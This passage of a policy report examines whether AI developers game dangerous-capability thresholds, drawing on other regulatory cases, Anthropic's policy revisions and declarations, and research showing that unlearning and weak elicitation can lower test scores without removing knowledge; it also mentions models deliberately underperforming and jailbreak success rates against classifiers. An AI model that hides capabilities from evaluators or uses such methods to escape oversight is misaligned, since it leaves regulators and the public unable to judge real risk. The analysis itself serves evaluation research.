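Gruber and colleagues conclude that the policy saved lives at a reasonable cost despite distorting medical decisions. Bunching alone is therefore not enough to show that a threshold has failed. Much of the cluster just under four hours consisted of patients whom staff had actually seen sooner, although the cluster by itself would have suggested that hospitals were cheating.

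### Why the results differ

The table compares the features that seem most likely to explain the results.

| Case | Who produces the score | Cheapest way to change what it shows | When the real outcome appears | Form of the consequence | Real outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | Credit bureaus and lenders | Stop collecting other information | Within about two years | A price based on documented facts | Worse loans at the same score |
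| Bank risk models | The banks | Leave out unfavourable judgements | Within a year | A smooth formula | More lending with less capital behind it |
| School tests | Mostly schools | Practise familiar questions | On other tests | Pass marks and a probation line | Little general gain in most comparisons |
| Car emissions | Laboratories, using cars the makers prepare | Prepare the car for the test | As soon as people drive the cars | Standards and national taxes | Smaller improvement than measured |
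| Emergency waits | Hospitals | Move patients on before four hours | Soon after treatment | A sharp time limit | Fewer deaths |

I think the results depended mostly on whether the easiest way to improve the score also improved the outcome. Emergency staff could meet the target only by getting patients out of the department sooner or by falsifying the records, and leaving sooner was good for many patients. Carmakers could improve their laboratory results without changing how the car performed on the road. Schools were in between, since practice at computation does teach children to compute. A target can therefore work well even when people respond to it for selfish reasons, if cheating is harder than doing the useful thing.

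A sharp cut-off mattered less than the example of the AI developer near a threshold might suggest. The banks' formula had no cut-off and still produced badly biased estimates, while the sharpest limit of the five, at four hours, produced the best result. This is consistent with the theory, in which a gradual schedule still distorts scores if gaming is easy, since a bank can easily leave an unfavourable opinion out of a loan file. Replacing a cut-off with a gradual schedule would therefore help much less in AI if weak testing is just as easy.

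Independent testing helps, but it isn't always enough. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, changing who chose and paid pollution auditors made their reports more accurate. In the mortgage case, independent bureaus already produced the credit scores, and the trouble was in what the scores left out.

Visible outcomes did not lead to a quick correction either. German banks could compare their estimates with actual defaults every year, but the estimates remained too low for at least five years. The gap between laboratory and road figures grew for most of a decade. The rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on mortgages without documentation by about 60% in November 2007, after the market had begun to collapse. In each case, the evidence was available well before anyone who could change the rule acted on it.

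### How AI evaluation compares

AI evaluation is most like the bank case, because the company that would face obligations after a high estimate also decides how hard to look for unfavourable evidence. Each choice can be defensible on its own, as a loan officer's silence about a company's managers would be. The easiest response is weaker elicitation, which does nothing to reduce the danger, so there is little reason to expect the accidental benefit seen in the emergency departments. The main exception would be a threshold that developers could most easily avoid by leaving dangerous material out of training.

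The problem may nevertheless be smaller in AI than it was in German banking. German banks wanted low risk estimates for nearly all their borrowers, whereas an AI developer has a reason to hide ability only near a threshold, and even there it may care more about safety or about advertising a high score. German supervisors also oversaw banks that often had more than 100 risk models each, with thousands of parameters. There are few enough frontier AI models that a competent regulator could examine each in detail.

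The small number of models is a much greater obstacle to measuring the effect. In 2008 the 45 German banks had 51,332 lending relationships under the new rules. Even at the lowest default rate in the study, about 2%, that would give more than a thousand defaults in a year to check the estimates against. A few frontier AI models a year can't provide a comparable amount of data.

Catastrophic harm from AI is also too rare to check test scores against. If the superforecasters' and experts' estimates for 2028 held every year, we would expect three major human-caused outbreaks in a thousand years, or seven if a trial found that AI made novices five times as successful in the laboratory. We could not plausibly observe outbreaks for long enough to tell the two rates apart. Cyber attacks are far more common, so records of actual incidents might eventually provide a check on hacking evaluations, as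 default records did for banks, although it is often hard to tell whether an attacker used AI and, if so, which model.

Researchers in the other fields also had something to compare the score with. In Chicago they had years of results from before the policy, in Texas they had the national test, and in the Netherlands they had the fuel that drivers bought for everyday driving. AI has no such baseline. Uplift trials are the nearest equivalent to the national test in Texas, but they are too slow and imprecise to serve as one.

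The German design would be the easiest to copy because its main comparison doesn't require anyone to observe the harm. It compares two estimates of the same thing, one with consequences for the person making it and one without. For AI, an outside group with equal access could repeat the developer's evaluation on the same model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest testers' scores for the same model typically differ by five points in either direction, and that developers subject to an obligation score their own models five points too low on average. Testing about ten models both ways would give an 80% chance of detecting the bias. The comparison would not show how much real-world risk a score indicates, and it would miss any weakness both testers shared, but the industry already releases enough models to try it within a year or two.

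## What thresholds changed inside AI companies

Until someone runs such a comparison, the best evidence of how thresholds affect AI companies is what those companies have built, declared and rewritten. Anthropic has left the fullest record. It has revised its policy eight times since 2023, and the person who led the biggest revision has described the good and bad effects the earlier versions had on the company.

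### Safeguards that a threshold brought about

Anthropic's early policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company promised to meet ASL-3 before releasing a model that could significantly help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help with such weapons.

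Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, mainly to work on its own policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions) without the policy or something very similar. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of the policy.

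Karnofsky attributes even more to coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers while keeping those systems fast and cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests triggered the filters, decide on exemption requests, and get partner companies that offer Claude to run the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous, so a public commitment from the leadership helped settle arguments. Anthropic also published a report on why its safeguards met the standard. When staff later considered loosening a safeguard, Karnofsky recalls, they often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next edition. That pressure came from publishing the report and would exist without any threat of a halt.

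Anthropic's researchers had published tests of the classifiers in early 2025. Of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, 86% worked on Claude without the classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. The classifiers added 23.7% to computing costs and made the model refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. When Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels. By January 2026 a newer design had reduced the extra computing cost to about 1%, which gives a company less reason to avoid an obligation to use the classifiers.

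A 4.4% success rate can leave more than 4.4% of the risk in place, because an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 16 would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, though, and an attacker needs many answers and may lose the account before getting them. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, one critic estimated that basically any model can be jailbroken with about ten hours' work, which would hardly delay anyone serious about building a biological weapon. The critic had spent only about five hours on the question and acknowledged that there might have been more progress behind the scenes. If the estimate is right, the classifiers stop casual users but do little to stop determined ones, who probably account for most of the expected harm.

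Safeguards lower the risk that a given score indicates by however much of the model's advantage they remove. For example, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A test of the underlying model gives one score for both, so nobody can tell from the score alone how dangerous either form is when used by the people who have access to it.

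Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had previously missed, and retroactively took a less favourable view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating still did not rise above "low", but anyone who had discounted the model's biology scores because the classifiers were running would have discounted them too much, even though no one had gamed anything.

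The policy also directed effort towards what it specified, much as Chicago's schools concentrated on the skills the Iowa test emphasised. Much of the security work for ASL-3 went into a few measures, above all limiting how much data can leave the company's systems, which makes model weights harder to steal. Karnofsky thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many threats. He is also unsure that resisting jailbreaks strongly on a few topics was worth the effort, compared with resisting them moderately on many.

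It is hard to know how much of this Anthropic would have done anyway. When it later withheld one of its 2026 models from general release, it said the policy's requirements were not the reason. LessWrong commenters on *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* disagreed about what that meant. Some thought the policy had failed to restrain a dangerous release, while others thought the model posed a specific threat outside the policy's scope, which the company handled separately. Either way, Anthropic restricted a valuable product when no threshold obliged it to. It might also have introduced some of the biology safeguards without a threshold, though probably later and with less cooperation between departments.

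OpenAI's first "High" designation in biology followed a similar course. In June 2025 the company said it expected its coming models to reach High and was already building safeguards for them. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, and treated it as High. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm, and it described the decision as precautionary. The prospect of reaching the threshold seems to have led OpenAI to prepare safeguards in advance, as intended. The date of the designation therefore reflects when OpenAI was ready as well as what the model could do.

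### The pressure not to declare

Anthropic had left ASL-4 and ASL-5 largely undefined, but staff generally understood them to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. These levels would apply once a model crossed either of two further thresholds, CBRN-4 (more serious help with weapons) or AI R&D-5 (dramatically faster AI research). The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable chance of a model doing so within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such defences in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting models so severely that the effect would be much the same. A RAND report that Anthropic cites describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

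People had hurried to meet ASL-3, which was demanding but achievable. ASL-4 instead left them to choose between long shots that would probably waste much effort and gradual improvements made in the hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Karnofsky compares the policy to a runner who trains for the world record and ends up slower than one who trains for a personal best.

It also affected risk assessment. Declaring that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5 could have done the company extreme damage, since the policy would then have required it to pause or slow down alone. Karnofsky describes an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", and the same pressure to declare that safeguards were on track to be strong enough. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he says he wished he weren't in that position.

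He also thought that a declaration would do the public little good, so the pressure was not purely commercial. His reason is the ambiguity he calls the grey zone, which even a large laboratory trial had not resolved in biology. He thought a company that paused inside that zone would look deluded and alarmist while its rivals raised money and hired people.

In the example of a developer near a threshold, concern for safety reduced gaming because the developer valued the safeguards that the threshold would bring. Karnofsky describes people who care about safety but believe that the obligation itself would do harm. They have both moral and commercial reasons to find that the model is below the threshold. Hiring safety-minded evaluators would not remove that bias, and might strengthen it if they felt sure that a safer company was staying competitive.

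Testimony like this is useful because few outsiders could have observed the pressure, and a company gains little by admitting to it. But Karnofsky had been arguing for the change since February 2025, and the distortion was one of his main arguments, so he had a reason to emphasise it. He also had a reason to believe that his colleagues had resisted the pressure. His account is good evidence that people inside the company felt the incentive, but much weaker evidence about whether it affected their decisions, since people are bad at noticing when pressure has influenced their judgement.

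The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report concluded that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR, which received additional private material, judged that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, so METR's finding doesn't refute Karnofsky. But it does suggest that Anthropic was willing to reach a reassuring conclusion on evidence that a careful outsider found insufficient.

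### How the rules moved

A developer that writes its own policy can also change what counts as crossing a threshold, or what it must do once a model crosses one. The table lists the revisions that matter most for declaring whether a model has crossed a threshold.

| Version | What changed | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive unaided became a "checkpoint"; a written argument replaced tests fixed in advance | One fewer automatic trigger, more room for judgement |
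| 2.2, May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard stopped covering sophisticated insiders | Easier to declare the standard met |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The implied pause and the AI R&D-4 threshold disappeared; stronger future security became a recommendation to the industry | Cheaper to declare a crossing, and one fewer to declare |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, gained the power to request outside review and approve the reviewers | Harder to defend a weak assessment |
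| 3.3, May 2026 | A new definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Unclear |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives the company's reasons for the 2024 changes. Anthropic had decided that a model's ability to copy itself, at the level first considered, did not call for ASL-3. It stopped fixing tests in advance because they could miss new risks or set off alarms too early, and because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Instead, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. This put the burden of proof on the company and made training a model to pass one known test less useful. But outsiders could no longer compare a score with a published number to check whether Anthropic had kept its commitments.

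The security revision, version 2.2, attracted suspicion because it took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3. The new wording excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard, such as technical staff with access to systems that handle model weights. Karnofsky says that people inside the company had disagreed about whether the standard covered such employees, and he thinks covering them would have been unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right, but Anthropic still adjusted the obligation to what it could deliver just before the obligation applied. Anthropic kept its promise to have ASL-3 in place, but "ASL-3" then meant less protection than a reader of the previous version would have expected.

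AI R&D-4 was Anthropic's threshold for a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. In February 2026, Anthropic declared that Opus 4.6 fell short of it but admitted that this was getting hard to establish. Version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold later that month. As Williams and Freund explain, this left a single threshold for AI research, roughly the old AI R&D-5, which a model meets if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic also stopped promising an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks of AI R&D-4 models to an acceptable level. The new policy acknowledged that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible. A model could now pass the old threshold without any formal declaration, so the absence of one after February 2026 is weaker evidence than before that no model has passed it.

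The third change concerned the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. The commitment always had an exception, which according to Williams and Freund originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped the language that implied a pause and separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do.

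Anthropic defends the separation by arguing that risk depends on every developer, and that if careful companies stop and others don't, the least careful set the pace. Version 3.0 still contains two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has developed, or is about to develop, a model that meets the AI research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make that argument. In that case, the delay lasts until Anthropic reduces risk at least as much as they do. Both promises move some of the pressure from Anthropic's assessment of its own model to its assessment of its rivals, which outsiders know even less about.

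### A broken promise or an honest correction

The commenter who doubted the classifiers had a larger complaint, that the revision was a meaningful breach of a promise. Anthropic employees had told the commenter more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often in reply to the accusation that Anthropic had gone back on earlier assurances about not advancing AI capabilities. The commenter had also warned that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before it had to meet it, but employees dismissed the warning.

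Karnofsky accepts part of this. The policy always allowed revisions, but he agrees that it easily gave the impression of a binding commitment and that Anthropic is responsible for that. He thinks flexible policies do more good when people inside a company believe in them, and that companies would abandon rigid promises as soon as they became painful. His critics might answer that if companies abandon a promise once it becomes painful, it has no effect in the cases it was written for.

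Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and became more positive. They compare three courses open to Anthropic. Keeping the promise and pausing would have meant falling behind. Keeping the promise and using the exit would have rewarded the company for arguing that its own contribution to the risk was small. They prefer the third course, which was to drop the promise and explain why. They also welcome the Risk Reports because these cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use and explain why the company decided to go ahead.

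They still have substantial worries. Releasing a model without adequate safeguards used to mean visibly breaking a commitment, which would have caused a scandal. A report that admits to high risk and defends the release anyway will not cause the same reaction. They consider this a smaller loss than some critics do, because they already doubted that Anthropic would have paused. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the extra disclosure, and they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

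The revision makes it easier for Anthropic to be honest about what its models can do, but it makes that honesty less useful, because declaring a capability now leads to less protection. It may also weaken later commitments, because people who have watched a company revise a requirement before it applied have less reason to prepare for the next one.

### One threshold, two documents

The first major test of the new arrangement was the threshold for AI research. By the summer of 2026, ordinary test scores were not much help in deciding whether a model had crossed it. In June, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. METR (2026) still thought the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because of background information from Anthropic. Attention therefore moved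 from single models to how fast the company's models were improving.

By then the threshold had a more detailed definition, one of two threshold changes since February listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have at the baseline rate. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company can "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast is enough.

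In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version, which METR read, put the factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also said it was plausible that its overall speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97.

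That result is very close to the cut-off, and the public wording placed it below. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. According to Zinner, METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been met at that point. This is therefore not a clear case of a company hiding a crossing, but it differs from Anthropic's approach in biology, where the company activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out a crossing.

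The estimates are far too rough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that scores on the company's main capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. When they included models from every developer, the growth estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. If so, weak testing in the past would make current progress look faster and help trigger a threshold based on the rate of change.

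In its first prospectus for selling shares to the public, filed on 26 October, Anthropic stated that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold. On 2 November it added that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR published its findings on 5 November. On 9 November, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day it filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), in which, Zinner reports, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

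The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. METR (2026) had also thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, strongly objected to the finding that the model had not triggered the threshold, because METR had just estimated the acceleration at about 1.9 and possibly as high as 3. In his view, such decisions are "a function of vibes", since Anthropic collects a lot of data and then makes a judgement that no particular number determines.

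Mowshowitz made the same complaint about biology, though he agreed with the result. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on viruses that infect bacteria said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days. Their estimate for work done with an earlier model was 8.4 days. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have changed that conclusion, and Anthropic's policy does not include one.

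#### Did lighter obligations make it easier to declare?

Karnofsky predicted in February that honesty would become easier once a finding no longer had drastic consequences. Less than nine months later, Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold resembling one that used to imply a pause. The threshold now triggers a serious amount of work, but it doesn't stop the company from training its next model. Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security projects, keep central records of its critical AI development and search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, examine its models' alignment systematically, and publish the results subject to outside review.

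The timing fits the prediction only loosely. The obligations had been light since February, but in August Anthropic still said publicly that the factor was below two, so something else must have changed between August and November.

Faster progress is the obvious possible explanation. METR considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, released in September, on tasks with checkable answers. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had still described the models' effect on its research as in line with current trends. If the company was near the threshold in summer, a few more months of strong results could have carried it across with no change in its incentives.

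Securities law is another possible reason for the disclosure. A company that sells shares to the American public can be liable for misleading statements or omissions in its prospectus. Silence would also have become awkward after 5 November, when outlets such as Scripps News, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reported METR's estimate. Careful lawyers seem to have made the revisions. In the first version, Anthropic warned that it might notice an acceleration only afterwards, and in the second it admitted that this had already happened. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, which one might expect if Anthropic disclosed it mainly to meet a legal duty.

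Investors may also have liked the news. The company planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a total of about $58 billion to $64 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the first filing as describing a business that is built on using AI to improve AI and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. In this setting, a developer has a reason to advertise a declaration, as it would a high benchmark score.

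These pressures all increased at once, so the episode can't show how much any one of them mattered. It does show that an AI company can declare a threshold crossed before its test results require it to, when declaring would do the company little harm and staying silent might do it a lot. Outsiders can't judge whether the declaration was early, late or right. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and Zinner notes that the redacted material included forecasts for future models.

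### Declarations at other companies

OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, caused a dispute about what a declaration requires. OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity, its first model to get that rating, as a precaution and without definitive proof. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accepted the rating but alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by not putting in place the safeguards its framework required at that level against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI denied this. It said those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own over long periods, which it judged GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. A company can therefore make a cautious declaration and still limit what it has to do by reading the obligation narrowly, which a count of declarations would not show.

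Google DeepMind's lower alert thresholds let it respond without declaring that a model is dangerous. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, had reached the alert threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. It added safeguards as a precaution while it continued to assess whether the model had reached the critical level. This intermediate step makes an uncomfortable result easier to report. It also allows a company to stay there for a long time, since further assessment can always seem reasonable.

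The table sets these decisions beside those at Anthropic and OpenAI's rating of Astra as Critical.

| Decision | What a crossing required | State of the evidence | Declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons, May 2025 | ASL-3 | Ambiguous | Yes, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, High in biology, July 2025 | Safeguards it had begun to build | Ambiguous | Yes, as a precaution |
| Google DeepMind, weapons alert, August 2025 | A closer look; it also added safeguards | Ambiguous | Alert only |
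| Anthropic, AI R&D-4, February 2026 | A written case that risks were acceptable | Ambiguous | No |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Security and misuse safeguards; the rest in dispute | Ambiguous | Yes, as a precaution |
| Anthropic, novel weapons, September 2026 | ASL-3 protections for more kinds of use | Some doubt | No |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity, September 2026 | A halt until it had specified safeguards | Strong | Yes |
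| Anthropic, pace of research, November 2026 | Security projects, monitoring and outside review | Partly forecasts | Yes |

Companies mostly declared a crossing when they could manage the consequences, and OpenAI declared one with burdensome consequences when the evidence was hard to dispute. The theory predicts this, but eight decisions at three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and several fit an innocent explanation equally well. Anthropic did not declare a crossing for novel weapons although the additional obligations were modest, which suggests it really thought the model fell short. It also published a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risks after finding that the model was below the AI R&D-4 threshold, so it gained little from that finding.

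Decisions were most exposed to pressure when the evidence was unclear and declaring a threshold crossed would have meant stopping. Anthropic faced the prospect of stopping whenever it assessed a model against CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 under its old policy. It never declared either threshold crossed, but a company under no pressure would have reported the same result if its models were below the thresholds. To find out whether pressure affected Anthropic's conclusions, someone with the same access and no stake in the result would have to examine the models again.

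## Lower scores without lower capability

Anyone re-examining those models would need more than the original scores, because a model can score lower on a dangerous-capability test without losing the ability. This can happen when training suppresses the answers, when testers stop before finding everything the model can do, or when the model deliberately underperforms. Researchers have demonstrated each of these, mostly in small models or staged experiments. There is much less evidence on whether any company has used them to escape an obligation.

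### Training that suppresses answers

Machine unlearning means making a trained model forget chosen material without retraining it from scratch. To measure how well it works on dangerous knowledge, researchers usually use WMDP, a multiple-choice test from 2024. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning, counts 1,273 WMDP questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions are proxies that cover material close to what an attacker would need, and the test's creators left out anything that experts flagged as sensitive. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

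*The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) also introduced an unlearning method. As a model reads text, it computes internal numbers called activations. The method trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text are more like those of a model with only a novice's knowledge of the subject, and penalises changes to its activations on ordinary text. In Zephyr-7B, a small open model, the biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and the cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

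To check whether the knowledge was gone, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the model's activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance, so the researchers concluded that the method did more than mask the knowledge. That was a reasonable inference, but these classifiers can detect only knowledge that shows up in the activations, and the model's weights may hold knowledge that doesn't.

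Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a stricter check. They made a model unlearn a set of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of major 20th-century events, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the score on the remaining facts jumps, the model must have kept them.

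The scores did jump after retraining. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods on three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. In every case, the unlearned model regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gives 25% accuracy. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean that the unlearned model had regained about four fifths of the original's knowledge above chance. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one experiment, the unlearning was so aggressive that the model's accuracy on other material fell to 25%, and retraining still recovered most of the facts.

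They found an exception when they taught a model random birthdays in an extra round of training and then made it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. They suspect that knowledge added late is shallower and easier to erase. Experiments that teach a model invented secrets and then remove them may therefore make unlearning look more effective than it is.

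Newer methods have much the same weakness. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 of them to WMDP, then briefly retrained most of the resulting models on 50 documents about the forgotten subjects. The table shows some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model. RMU is the WMDP team's own method, in the version later studies use.

| Unlearning method | Biology score after unlearning | Biology score after brief retraining | General knowledge after unlearning |
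|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8% | – | 65.7% |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% |
| Gradient ascent (training in reverse on the unwanted text) | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% |

Gradient ascent resisted the retraining only because it had damaged the model so badly that it was close to guessing on every subject. The 50 documents came from the same collection that Ataee and Triantafillou had used for the unlearning, so the retraining may have taught the model a little as well as restoring what it knew. But the scores returned almost exactly to their original level, and 50 documents are very few to relearn a subject from.

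Some methods lower a model's scores while leaving its stored knowledge in place. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) redirects a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, while its general score fell by less than a point. Anyone with the weights could recover the original model by leaving out the redirection. Even so, researchers commonly treat a lower score as proof of forgetting, as *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) still does with lower WMDP accuracy.

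### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to keep models from ever learning the material. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Their stricter filter dropped every document with at least two blocklisted terms, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. In the final phase, a gentler version also used a classifier to keep flagged documents whose biology was harmless. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

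The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also largely resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on some 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards could withstand. This resistance makes it less likely that Ataee and Triantafillou's 50 documents had taught their models much, because if so little text could teach the subject from scratch, the filtered models should have learned it quickly.

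O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's activations on harmful text, much as unlearning does. Circuit breaking lowered the multiple-choice score slightly more than filtering did. They then retrained both kinds of model on ordinary encyclopedia text unrelated to biological threats. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. Two models with nearly the same score could therefore carry very different risks once someone altered them. A regulator who saw only the scores from before retraining would have slightly preferred the circuit-broken model, even though it was the more dangerous of the two.

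Filtered models still answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might. Circuit breaking resisted this, so the two methods complement each other, but no defence withstood retraining combined with a supplied passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the passage without the model. But a novice who can't follow the passage might still gain a lot from having a model explain it.

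The blocklist also came from the papers behind WMDP's biology questions. The filter was broad but concentrated on the subjects the test measures, so material on other dangerous subjects could remain in the training data without affecting the score. The models were small, and a frontier model that reasons well about biology might work out some of what the filter removed.

### Which of these is gaming?

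Filtering is mostly a real response, because it leaves the model with less of the dangerous knowledge. Unlearning is harder to classify. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can undo it with a small amount of retraining, so unlearning lowers the score but hardly changes the risk. That counts as gaming in this report, even if the developer believed the knowledge was gone.

If the developer keeps the weights and users can't retrain the model, unlearning does make the answers harder to get. It is then a safeguard, and in the formula for added harm it belongs in g, the share of the model's advantage that safeguards remove. If the developer instead counts it as a reduction in p₁, what someone could do with free use of the model, the model appears to fall below the threshold. The obligation to protect its weights may then never apply, even though unlearning would do little to stop someone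 who stole them.

This is more worrying because, once a model is finished, making it fail hundreds of questions seems easier than leaving certain papers out of its training data. Each of Ataee and Triantafillou's unlearning runs took roughly 10 to 15 minutes on one machine with three graphics processors. Filtering also takes few resources, but a developer has to do it before training. A developer that discovers an unwelcome score after training can use only the methods that mostly hide knowledge.

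In the earlier example of a developer near a threshold, hiding ten points cost as much as accepting the obligation. RMU hid 37 points on the biology test. Suppose that a developer could hide 40 points for the cost of the obligation, and that nobody checked. Every model with a true capability from 50 to 90 would then escape the obligation, and total risk would be 4,240 instead of 2,440. The threshold would remove only 15% of the original risk, rather than just over half.

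A large company would find this harder. With the same settings, most of the methods barely changed Qwen3-32B, the biggest model in Ataee and Triantafillou's study, so larger models may need more work. Unlearning also damages related skills that customers want. On a general test of computer security, the Llama model scored 58% after RMU, against about 80% after methods that left it essentially unaltered. A tester who noticed such an unusual gap in a model's knowledge could briefly retrain the model to see what knowledge returned.

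### How far the score depends on the tester

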